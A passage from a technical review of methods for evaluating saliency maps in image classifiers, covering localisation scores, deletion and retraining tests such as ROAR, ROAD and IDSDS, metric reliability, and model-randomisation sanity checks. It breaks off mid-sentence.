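DPP therefore equals 0.5 whenever a and b are equal, even if all the attribution lies inside the region. This matters for plain gradients, whose positive and negative values are often adjacent. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the plain gradient maps had an RRA of 0.25 to 0.30, above the chance level of 0.18, while their DPP stayed within 0.005 of 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus interpret such DPP values as random allocation, but they could equally come from maps that concentrate somewhat on the infected area and have both positive and negative values there.

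The sign of a plain gradient can depend on the background, so a map that lies exactly on a dark ball can be entirely negative and have a DPP of 0. DPP makes more sense for methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose signs mark contributions to the logit.

Chance is a weak baseline for photographs, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%. Plain gradient maps from three networks scored 76.0% to 79.3%, only 7 to 10 points more than a method that ignores both the image and the network. On a harder subset, where the objects covered less than a quarter of the image and another class was present, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and the gradient maps scored 56.8% to 61.4%. Reporting the centre score alongside the map's score would show how much of a result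 comes from the photograph's composition.

### Small regions, coarse maps and bounding boxes

A slight displacement lowers RRA more when the annotated region is small. The average mask has 709 pixels on the collapsed-lung X-rays and 14,885 on the pet photographs, the same areas as squares about 27 and 122 pixels wide. Suppose the highest-scored pixels form a square of the right size, but 10 pixels too far to the right and 10 too low. RRA is then 0.39 for the smaller square and 0.84 for the larger one.

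A coarse map also limits the score it can realistically reach, and that limit depends on where the lesion falls on the map's grid. On a 224-pixel image, a ResNet's last feature grid has 7 by 7 cells, and each cell covers 1,024 pixels, more than the average collapsed-lung mask. Suppose Grad-CAM highlights a single cell and a square region of 709 pixels lies at its centre. Bilinear enlargement, which blends neighbouring cells, leaves only about 43% of the attribution inside the region. If the region is instead centred on the corner where four cells meet, about 17% remains inside, whether Grad-CAM highlights one of those cells or all four.

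Coarse maps can have an advantage when the annotated region is large. Cedro and Chlebus point out that a smooth map can fill a large mask, while a speckled one loses mass to scattered pixels. They argue that resolution does not explain all their results, because another coarse method, which shuffles 16-pixel patches between images and measures the effect on performance, produced different trends from Grad-CAM. That shows that resolution is not the only influence, but not how much it matters. Comparing the maps at equal resolution, by averaging each one over the same grid, would come closer to measuring that.

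Scores drop on small objects partly because the chance level is lower. Raatikainen and Rahtu found that Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 placed 30.5% of its attribution on the target across all objects, but 11.9% for objects smaller than a tenth of the image. This drop alone does not establish that the maps are worse. A tolerance margin, by contrast, raises the chance level. In a 224-pixel image, the 15-pixel margin of the original pointing game turns a 30-pixel square into a 60-pixel one, which raises its chance level from 1.8% to 7.2%.

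Many datasets have bounding boxes instead of exact outlines. If an object fills half of its box, a map spread evenly over the box scores 100% against the box and 50% against the object. Scoring against a box can also hide a model's reliance on the background beside the object. Nishankar and colleagues therefore treat the pointing game on boxes, where scores can saturate, as a lenient, best-case test. Their main measure of localisation is the energy-based pointing game with exact outlines.

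Box-based scores are also hard to compare between papers. In *IS-CAM* (2020), maps from six methods related to Grad-CAM had between 42.5% and 43.2% of their mass inside the boxes on the same network, a spread too narrow to support a ranking. One of these methods, Score-CAM, scored 43.1% there, 51.1% in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, and over 60% in its own paper, all on ImageNet photographs. Differences in average box size could explain some of this variation. In Nishankar and colleagues' images, where a random point falls inside the box 61% of the time, a score of 43% would be worse than chance.

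### A bad map or a model that looks elsewhere

A low score, even a well-calibrated one, can mean either that the map is wrong or that it accurately shows a model using evidence outside the region. For example, the maps that exposed reliance on laterality markers in the COVID-19 study would have scored lower against a lung mask than a method that only traced the outline of the lungs.

Arras and colleagues object that localisation tests on ordinary photographs can penalise a map for correctly showing that the classifier used the background. Image classifiers can fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and can report a herd of sheep in a green, hilly landscape that contains none, so the background does influence them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' failure cases, the map for "sink" pointed to the tap, and they attribute this to sinks and taps usually appearing together. The pointing game counted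 this as a miss, although the map was correct if the network recognises sinks by their taps.

High scores are ambiguous too. A map concentrated at the centre of the image or along strong edges can overlap the object even when the model relies on the background, so a method that scores higher than another on the same model is not necessarily more faithful. If the same method scores higher on a different model, that model may rely more on the annotated region, or the method may work better on that model.

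Arguably, the score can still be used to audit the model and the map together. Cedro and Chlebus recommend localisation scores alongside accuracy, because accuracy alone may not reveal faults in how a model reaches its predictions. A hospital that wants heatmaps to help clinicians catch errors needs a model that bases its predictions on visible signs of the disease and a map that highlights those signs. If the heatmaps miss the disease, the model and map together have failed at that task, whichever is at fault.

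The reply holds when the mask includes all the evidence a sound model might use and the map is fine enough to show it, but neither condition is guaranteed. For instance, a collapsed lung can push the heart and windpipe to one side, and a model that used this displacement would be relying on real medical evidence outside the mask. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that relevant context may lie outside the annotated region. The audit also works better for rejecting a combination than for approving one, since a high score can arise for the wrong reasons.

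A score's distance from chance also matters. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the near-zero scores on collapsed-lung X-rays may mean that the models rely on cues outside the marked areas. The RRA values ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03, with a chance level of 0.014. Maps that consistently highlighted some other feature could produce such values, but so could pure noise. The scores are a reason to distrust these heatmaps, but showing that the models learned shortcuts would require an intervention like the marker swap.

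### Scoring when the location of the evidence is known

Arras and colleagues built a task in which the evidence has a known location, to separate the quality of the map from the behaviour of the model. Their images show 3 to 10 simple shapes on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The marked region is the object the question is about. The network answered 98.2% of 39,761 such questions correctly, and the researchers scored the maps for those correct answers.

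The surface carries no information about the answer, but the network might still have used objects other than the target. Questions about colour help to check this, because only the target itself shows its colour. Restricting the test to these questions raised the scores of the three best methods by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the network relied mainly on the target for the other questions too.

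Under these conditions, differences between methods are more informative about the maps. On average, the plain gradient placed 49% of its mass on the target, input times gradient 43%, SmoothGrad 60% and Integrated Gradients 71%. The best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the logit among the units of each layer in turn, reached 85%. Integrated Gradients used the average colour of the training images as its baseline. With a black baseline, it scored only 27% on the same network and questions, so the choice of baseline accounts for the whole difference.

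Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods. This result may not carry over to ResNets, where Grad-CAM's weights describe the last layer exactly. The network in this experiment compares pairs of grid positions after its convolutional layers, and Grad-CAM discards information about which positions mattered when it averages the gradient over the grid.

Object size had a large effect even in this controlled setting. On targets of more than 1,000 pixels, about 6% of the image, the plain gradient's share of mass rose from 49% to 82%. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on the mix of object sizes in the test.

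Every method except Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and a close relative of the latter placed at least 27% of its mass on the empty surface. A correct gradient can be high on the surface beside an object, as it can beside a nodule, so this isn't necessarily an error in the map.

### An experiment with users

Localisation scores also don't show whether people can use the maps. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, an online experiment with graduates in information and communication technology, 166 of whom were included in the analysis. Each participant saw maps from either Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive gradients as it works back through the network, while LIME alters parts of the image and measures how the output changes.

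All the maps came from the same ResNet-50. In each of 12 trials, participants saw three images from one ImageNet class with their maps. They estimated the network's accuracy on that class, then predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly. The researchers also computed seven mathematical metrics for the maps, including the energy-based pointing game with bounding boxes.

| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | Wrong predictions about single images | Share of mass inside the box |
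|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% | 0.39 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% | 0.44 |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% | 0.41 |

Participants given Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy significantly better than either other group and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. Yet Grad-CAM had the lowest localisation score of the three methods, while Guided Backpropagation ranked first on four of the seven metrics, including localisation. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants' opinions of the maps did not indicate which ones helped most.

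Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how the maps were displayed. The Grad-CAM maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph and the LIME maps over a faint one, while the Guided Backpropagation maps were shown without one, although all participants saw the original images above the maps. The experiment had no group without maps, so it does not show that any of the three helped. Error rates of 37% to 40% are only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing.

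Localisation predicted participants' performance better when Kares and colleagues compared classes within each method. For Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, participants estimated accuracy better on classes whose maps had a larger share of their mass inside the box. An increase of 0.1 in this share was associated with an error about 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation. For LIME, the association was weaker and not significant. Across all seven metrics and three methods, 12 of the 21 associations were significant, but only 5 of these were in the direction the researchers expected. For example, participants using Grad-CAM and LIME estimated accuracy better on classes whose maps were less stable.

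The count of 5 may be too low. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as the sign of a concise map. They computed the score with the software package Quantus. Nishankar and colleagues used the same package and describe its sparseness score as a Gini-style coefficient, which rises as the attribution becomes more concentrated. If the score Kares and colleagues used also works this way, two of the seven surprising associations had the expected direction, and Guided Backpropagation led on five metrics instead of four.

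The evidence for these associations is thin. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. Having many participants does not make up for having so few classes, so the p-values are probably too low. Localisation may also be correlated with something else that makes a class easy to judge, such as the network nearly always classifying it correctly. Kares and colleagues conclude that the metrics they tested cannot replace user studies.

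## Testing a map by removing parts of the image

A deletion test removes the parts of an image that a saliency map scores highest and measures how much the model's output changes. It tests the map's faithfulness and, unlike a localisation score, needs no annotated region. Having to replace the removed parts with something else complicates the test.

### Incremental deletion

The most common version, incremental deletion, starts by ranking the pixels or patches by their scores. The tester replaces the highest-ranked patch with a supposedly uninformative value, such as black or the dataset's average colour, runs the model again, and records the probability of the class it originally predicted. The tester then replaces the next patch as well, and continues until a chosen share of the image has gone. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give a common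 way to summarise L such steps:

score = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ (p₀ − pₖ)

Here p₀ is the probability for the intact image and pₖ is the probability after k deletions. A higher score means the probability fell sooner, which suggests that the map ranked the important patches first. Other researchers report the average probability across the deletions, where lower is better. Researchers can also delete the lowest-ranked patches first, which should hardly change the output if the map is good. A related test, insertion, restores the highest-ranked patches to an empty image.

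These scores depend on the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the logit of the other class stays at 0 as the tester deletes three patches. The last two columns show a copy of the model with all its logits doubled.

| Patches deleted | Logit | Probability | Doubled logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
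| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.27 | −2 | 0.12 |

The copy's map appears better by the score in the formula, which rises from 0.29 to 0.36, but worse by the average probability, which rises from 0.60 to 0.62. Yet the two models always predict the same class, and their gradient maps rank the pixels identically. Hesse and colleagues therefore consider incremental deletion unsuitable for comparing maps from different models. Testing each model only on the images it classifies most confidently would reduce the problem, but they point out that those images may not represent the rest.

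Recording accuracy instead of probability removes the dependence on calibration, since doubling the logits never changes which class scores highest. Accuracy still depends on how robust the model is to having parts of the image removed. A model with an excellent map might keep its accuracy because it can recognise the object from the parts that remain.

### Deleted images are unlike the training data

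When black squares cover parts of a photograph, the model's output may fall because the squares hide evidence, or because the model responds erratically to images unlike those it saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

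The choice of replacement can also hide real differences between maps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) deleted patches from breast MRI scans and tracked the confidence of a transformer classifying them. They compared six variants of gradient-based methods with a random deletion order. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

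| Replacement | Random order | Best method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below the normal range | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White, far above the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| The scan's own minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Patch excluded from attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

When patches were replaced with extreme black, even the best map looked barely better than a random one. Excluding patches from the attention computation gave the widest gap between the best map and a random one. This method removes a patch without giving the model a strange value, but it only works in transformers. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their deletion results support a narrower conclusion, because Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout ranked in the top two with all four replacements,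 and the confidence intervals of these two methods overlapped. The model was also right on only 57% of the 116 test scans.

### Retraining the model or filling in the gaps

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better map. They did this for 18 attribution methods and variants on three datasets, replacing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting.

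Hooker and colleagues showed what retraining adds with a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information. They deliberately ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted useless features, so the ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until they had deleted 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

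On photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random deletion. One squares each map before averaging, and the other takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

ROAR tests a new network, which may not use the same evidence as the one the map explains. Suppose a network relies on the laterality markers in chest X-rays, a perfect map highlights them all, and the tester deletes them. The new network could learn to use the lungs instead, so accuracy might hardly fall and the perfect map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, so they test several levels of deletion.

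Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the deleted area. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map leads the tester to delete the object, which leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can tell the side from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. To measure this effect, they trained a ResNet-18 only on the shapes of the deleted areas in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

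Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes deleted pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD finds all the missing values together by solving a system of linear equations. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours. The filled images are close enough to ordinary photographs that Rong and colleagues skip the retraining, which cuts the time to score one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

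They judged the new filling by whether it made the results more consistent. Deleting the most important pixels first should rank attribution methods similarly to deleting the least important first. With retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 when deleted pixels were filled with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one deletion order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. These figures come from eight methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, and two rankings can agree without either being correct. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses both ROAR and ROAD, along with insertion and deletion, to evaluate its new method.

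Blurry maps also score better on ROAR and ROAD. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps without using the network or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the network. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Among the unblurred maps, blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted.

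Some of this improvement could be real, since averaging neighbouring gradients can reduce noise and make the information already in the map easier to use. But Song and colleagues also compared two kinds of deletion that don't depend on the network. A retrained network was still 71% accurate after they deleted half the pixels of bird photographs at random, but only 28% accurate after they deleted one random rectangle of the same area. Compact maps therefore have an advantage over speckled ones in ROAR, whether or not they are more faithful.

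### The in-domain single-deletion score

Deleting one small part at a time keeps the image closer to the original than deleting many parts together. An early score, the faithfulness correlation, deletes single pixels and computes the Pearson correlation between the pixels' attributions and the resulting drops in the model's output. Hesse and colleagues' in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) uses larger patches and first fine-tunes the model on images with such patches deleted.

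They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid of 16 patches. They then train a pretrained model for 30 more epochs, or passes through the training set, replacing one randomly chosen patch with zeros in half of the training images. Zero is the average colour after the usual preprocessing. The test compares each intact image with versions that lack one patch, so the model receives intact and damaged images in the same proportions as in training. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position gives no information about the class. One fine-tuned model can also be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR requires new networks for each.

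For each test image, they record how far the logit of the correct class drops when they delete each patch, and add up the attribution inside each patch. The score is the Spearman correlation between these two lists, averaged over all images:

IDSDS = average over images of Spearman(attribution per patch, logit drop per patch)

Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. Take an image with four patches, attributions of (5, 3, 2, 0) and logit drops of (4, 1, 2, 0). The attributions have the ranks (1, 2, 3, 4) and the drops have the ranks (1, 3, 2, 4). The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. With n = 4 patches,

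correlation = 1 − 6 × 2 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Doubling all the logits changes the drops to (8, 2, 4, 0), which have the same ranks, so the score is still 0.8. A map unrelated to the drops scores 0 on average.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, no gradient-based method scored close to 0.8. The scores also show the effect of discarding the sign of the attribution.

| Method | Signed scores | Absolute values |
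|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients, average-colour baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| Input times gradient | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Plain gradient | | 0.127 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | |

Signed scores were clearly better for both versions of Integrated Gradients, but incremental deletion gave the opposite result on the same network. In that test, Integrated Gradients with the average-colour baseline scored 0.162 with signs and 0.264 without (higher is better). When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every deletion, the signed versions did best in that test too. They suggest that signs matter more when the damaged image is close to the one the map explains, and that magnitudes matter more when most of the image has been deleted.

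Extra training to accustom the model to deletions also changed which method ranked first. Grad-CAM led Integrated Gradients with the noise baseline 0.342 to 0.261 before this training, but Integrated Gradients led 0.255 to 0.236 after it. The full rankings with and without the extra training still had a correlation of 0.89, so the training mattered most when methods had similar scores.

Models designed to be explainable scored higher than any of these methods. B-cos ResNet-50, whose layers push its weights to align with the input, reached 0.314, and BagNet-33 reached 0.797. BagNet scored so high largely because it computes class evidence separately for small squares of the image, 33 pixels wide, and averages it. Deleting a patch therefore removes roughly that patch's own contribution, which is what the map displays. A map can be highly faithful when the model is simple, but the simpler model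 was also less accurate. BagNet-33 classified 68.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Depth, width and architecture

Hesse and colleagues then kept the attribution methods fixed and changed the model. They call a model's maps more correct if the IDSDS rises for most methods. Their 2024 results for ImageNet classifiers follow, with accuracies measured after the extra training.

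| Change to the model | Effect on IDSDS | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to 50, 101 and 152 | Falls with depth | 70.6, 76.9, 77.9, 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 to a wider ResNet-50 | Falls for almost all methods | 76.9 to 78.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Rises | 76.9 to 72.1 |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | Falls | 76.9 to 82.7 |
| Batch normalisation removed from ResNet-50 | Rises for all methods | 76.9 to 75.1 |
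| Remaining bias terms removed as well | Rises further for almost all methods | 75.1 to 73.3 |

Deeper and wider ResNets had less faithful maps. Maps from VGG networks, an older type of CNN, also became less faithful with depth. The study presents these comparisons as plots, which show the direction of each change more clearly than its size. It also used only one pretrained network per architecture. Repeating the fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 with five random seeds hardly changed the scores, but that does not show how much they would vary if the pretraining were repeated.

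The number of parameters does not explain the differences between families. VGG-16 had the most faithful maps of the three models, although it has about 138 million parameters, more than five times as many as ResNet-50 and well above the number in ViT-B/16. The results also do not establish that noisy gradients cause the decline with depth, as the pessimistic argument about model size would predict, because accuracy rose along with depth and width. Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to achieve a lower best IDSDS.

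Removing batch normalisation and bias terms also has an effect, so depth isn't the only influence. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values and adds a learned constant, and bias terms are also learned constants. These constants contribute to the logit but don't belong to any pixel. In a ReLU network without them, the logit exactly equals the sum of input times gradient, so the map accounts for the whole output. Removing batch normalisation may also help in some other way, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of removing the constants.

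*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reused the protocol for a new attribution method. Its ResNet-50 scores for Integrated Gradients, 0.194 and 0.252, were almost the same as the originals. On the images each model classified correctly, out of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set, Integrated Gradients with the noise baseline scored 0.494 on VGG-16, 0.252 on ResNet-50 and 0.137 on ViT-B/16. These results confirm the order of the three architectures, but the study did not vary depth or width within a family.

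DECAF also includes a reference score that complicates comparisons between models. The reference map gives the exact size of the logit change caused by deleting each patch, but not whether the logit rose or fell. It scored 0.673 on VGG-16, 0.378 on ResNet-50 and 0.062 on ViT-B/16. If every deletion lowered the logit, it would score 1 on all three models. If deletions raised the logit about as often as they lowered it, its expected score would be near 0.

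A low IDSDS for an absolute-value map on a ViT is therefore weak evidence against the map, because even perfect magnitudes would score close to zero. This limit does not apply to signed methods such as Integrated Gradients, so it cannot explain their lower scores on the ViT. Patches may still be harder for any method to rank when deleting them changes the model's output only slightly, in either direction. If deleting a patch also has more mixed effects in deeper ResNets, that could contribute to the decline in scores with depth.

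### What the score leaves out

IDSDS cannot assess anything smaller than a patch. On a 224-pixel image, each of the 16 patches covers 3,136 pixels, more than four times the average marked area in the collapsed-lung X-rays. A map centred on the collapse and a map centred well beside it could receive the same score. Hesse and colleagues also tried 64 patches. The methods ranked similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but most scores lay between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful.

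Evidence that appears in more than one place can also go undetected when parts are deleted one at a time. In the earlier example of min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), deleting either input alone changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant in this test. The same would happen with a model that recognises a dog equally well from its head or its body. If larger models use more duplicate evidence, their IDSDS could fall even though their maps are no worse. Hesse and colleagues reply that every explanation simplifies the model and that there is no single correct simplification. That justifies using single deletions as one measure of faithfulness, but not as the only one.

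Methods that delete patches to compute their maps have an advantage when the test also deletes patches. In the DECAF experiments, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by switching off combinations of patches, had the highest IDSDS, at 0.447. On synthetic bird images, where the test filled the deleted parts in ways the methods had not used, KernelSHAP scored 0.299 and the new method scored 0.406. Gradient methods don't have this advantage, so their lower IDSDS is partly due to how importance is defined in the score.

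The test also examines a fine-tuned copy of the model. Hesse and colleagues compared the probabilities that a ResNet-50 and its copy gave to the correct class. These differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between an original ResNet-50 and an original VGG-16. The Grad-CAM maps of the ResNet-50 and its copy were similarly close. On images missing the most damaging patch, however, the copy was right 54.0% of the time and the original 41.9%. This difference was expected, because the fine-tuning was meant to accustom the copy to deleted patches. The change ranged from 4 to 13 percentage points across the models, so some copies may be closer to their originals than others. Checking a deployed classifier also requires its weights, suitable training data and several hours of computing time, about seven for a ResNet-50.

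### The reliability of the metrics

Since nobody knows the true map, Tomsett and colleagues asked whether faithfulness metrics at least give consistent results. They borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where several raters give the same tests to one person. Here each image acts as a rater, and each attribution method is a test given to the network. If a metric is reliable, most images should produce the same ranking of methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement:

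α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order on every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Tomsett and colleagues tested incremental deletion and the faithfulness correlation on one CIFAR-10 network, with four attribution methods and an edge detector that doesn't use the network. They found that the metrics can be statistically unreliable for individual maps, so rankings of methods based on them can be untrustworthy. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, a 2023 follow-up, also uses alpha and proposes changes to the classifier's training to raise it.

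If the ranking of methods changes from image to image, this matters most to someone with a single X-ray, because the method that is best on average may not be best for that patient. It matters less when comparing methods over a whole dataset, because an average over 50,000 images can be stable even if the rankings for individual images differ. This is how IDSDS could give nearly the same ranking with every fine-tuning seed.

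Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same approach to metrics that do not remove any of the image. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of which showed the class under study, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on those two. They also computed scores from negative attribution, such as how much of the attribution on the other two photographs was negative. They ran the tests on a ResNet-50, a smaller VGG-11 and B-cos versions of both.

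For ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 when the photographs showed cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for 10,000 mosaics drawn from all the ImageNet classes. For VGG-11, alpha stayed below 0.6. These values do not show that mosaics make better tests than deletion, because alpha depends on which methods are compared. Rankings can be more consistent across images when some methods are much better than others. Fresz and colleagues compared a larger and more varied set of methods than Tomsett and colleagues did, including the B-cos networks, whose maps come from different models.

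A reliable metric can also measure the wrong thing. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with all its attribution on a single pixel of the right photograph would score perfectly on their metrics but give the user almost no information. Their metrics usually ranked the attribution methods differently, and no method did well on every metric. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes similar disagreement among ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion.

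In 2026, Poolpol and colleagues found that a comparison can also depend on whether a map explains one class or the model's processing in general. Attention rollout gives the same map for every class, while Grad-CAM gives a different one for each. In their breast MRI test, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.336 when it explained a particular class. When they averaged its maps over all three classes, the score worsened to 0.475, behind attention rollout's 0.413 and close to the 0.512 of random deletion. The averaged version also used absolute gradients, so part of the change may come from losing the gradients' sign. Even so, Grad-CAM beat attention rollout only when its maps were class-specific.

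Faithfulness scores also poorly predict how useful a map is to people in practice. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found this for deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness metric.

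## Checking that a map depends on the model and stays stable

A randomisation test checks whether a saliency map depends at all on what the model has learned, which is a more basic property than faithfulness. Unlike a deletion test, it changes the model and keeps the image the same, so there is no need to decide what should replace a deleted patch.

### The tests of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight randomisation test, they computed a map for a trained network, replaced learned weights with random ones, and computed the map again for the same image. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on the replaced weights. In the cascading version, they started at the output and randomised one more block of layers at each step until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a CNN trained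 on ImageNet. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

In the label randomisation test, the labels of the training images were shuffled and a new network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

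They compared maps using the Spearman correlation of the signed scores, the Spearman correlation of the scores' absolute values, the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed almost the same even when all the network's weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain this.

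After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, maps from input times gradient and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird, and the magnitudes of their scores still correlated strongly with the original magnitudes. The correlation between signed scores, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Multiplication by the input explains much of this. Suppose 80% of an image is black, with a value of zero, and two networks have unrelated gradients. Both maps are zero at the same 80% of pixels. If the other pixels are equally bright, the expected rank correlation between the maps' absolute values is about 0.98, although the maps share only the black background. The correlation between their signed values is about zero because the signs are unrelated. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan,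 Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map and makes results similar whatever the weights.

### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed that its output can closely resemble a saliency map, and that the methods whose maps resembled it most were the ones that failed their checks. Edges often outline the object, so a viewer may take them as evidence that the network recognised it.

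"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" traces the resemblance between saliency maps and edge detector output to convolution itself, using a network with one convolutional layer whose ReLU outputs add up to the logit. Each pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to active units. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

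For example, take a row of six pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. An untrained filter subtracts twice each pixel's value from the value of its right-hand neighbour. Its five outputs are −1, −1, 1, −3 and −3, so only the third unit is on. The gradients are 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0, and the map marks the edge although the filter has learned nothing. A random filter that adds neighbouring pixels would instead keep all five units on and give a flat map, except at the ends of the row.

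### Disputes over what a failure means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images can determine the test's result. In MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset that Adebayo and colleagues used alongside ImageNet, each image contains only a digit, so even a random network responds to the digit. A correct map of the trained network also highlights the digit, so the two networks' maps can match even if the method works perfectly. Photographs with one centred object may cause the same problem.

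Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they combined two small photographs, one from each of two groups of classes, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify the photograph from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. On the paired photographs, the trained network's map was positive only on the photograph that determined the label, while the random network's map covered both.

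The evidence consists of example maps for two methods, without similarity scores. It shows that Guided Backpropagation depends on the model, at least on these tasks. The method may still be unreliable on ordinary photographs, where the map from a broken network could contain a convincing outline of a bird. Because the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass the modified test, Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that passing may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones.

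Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two tests. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients under weight randomisation, but much better than them in a deletion test that replaced patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Deletion tests have faults too, so the contradiction does not show which test was wrong. Binder and colleagues then identified two faults in the randomisation test.

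The first is in the similarity measure. For a patch A of one map and the same patch B of the other,

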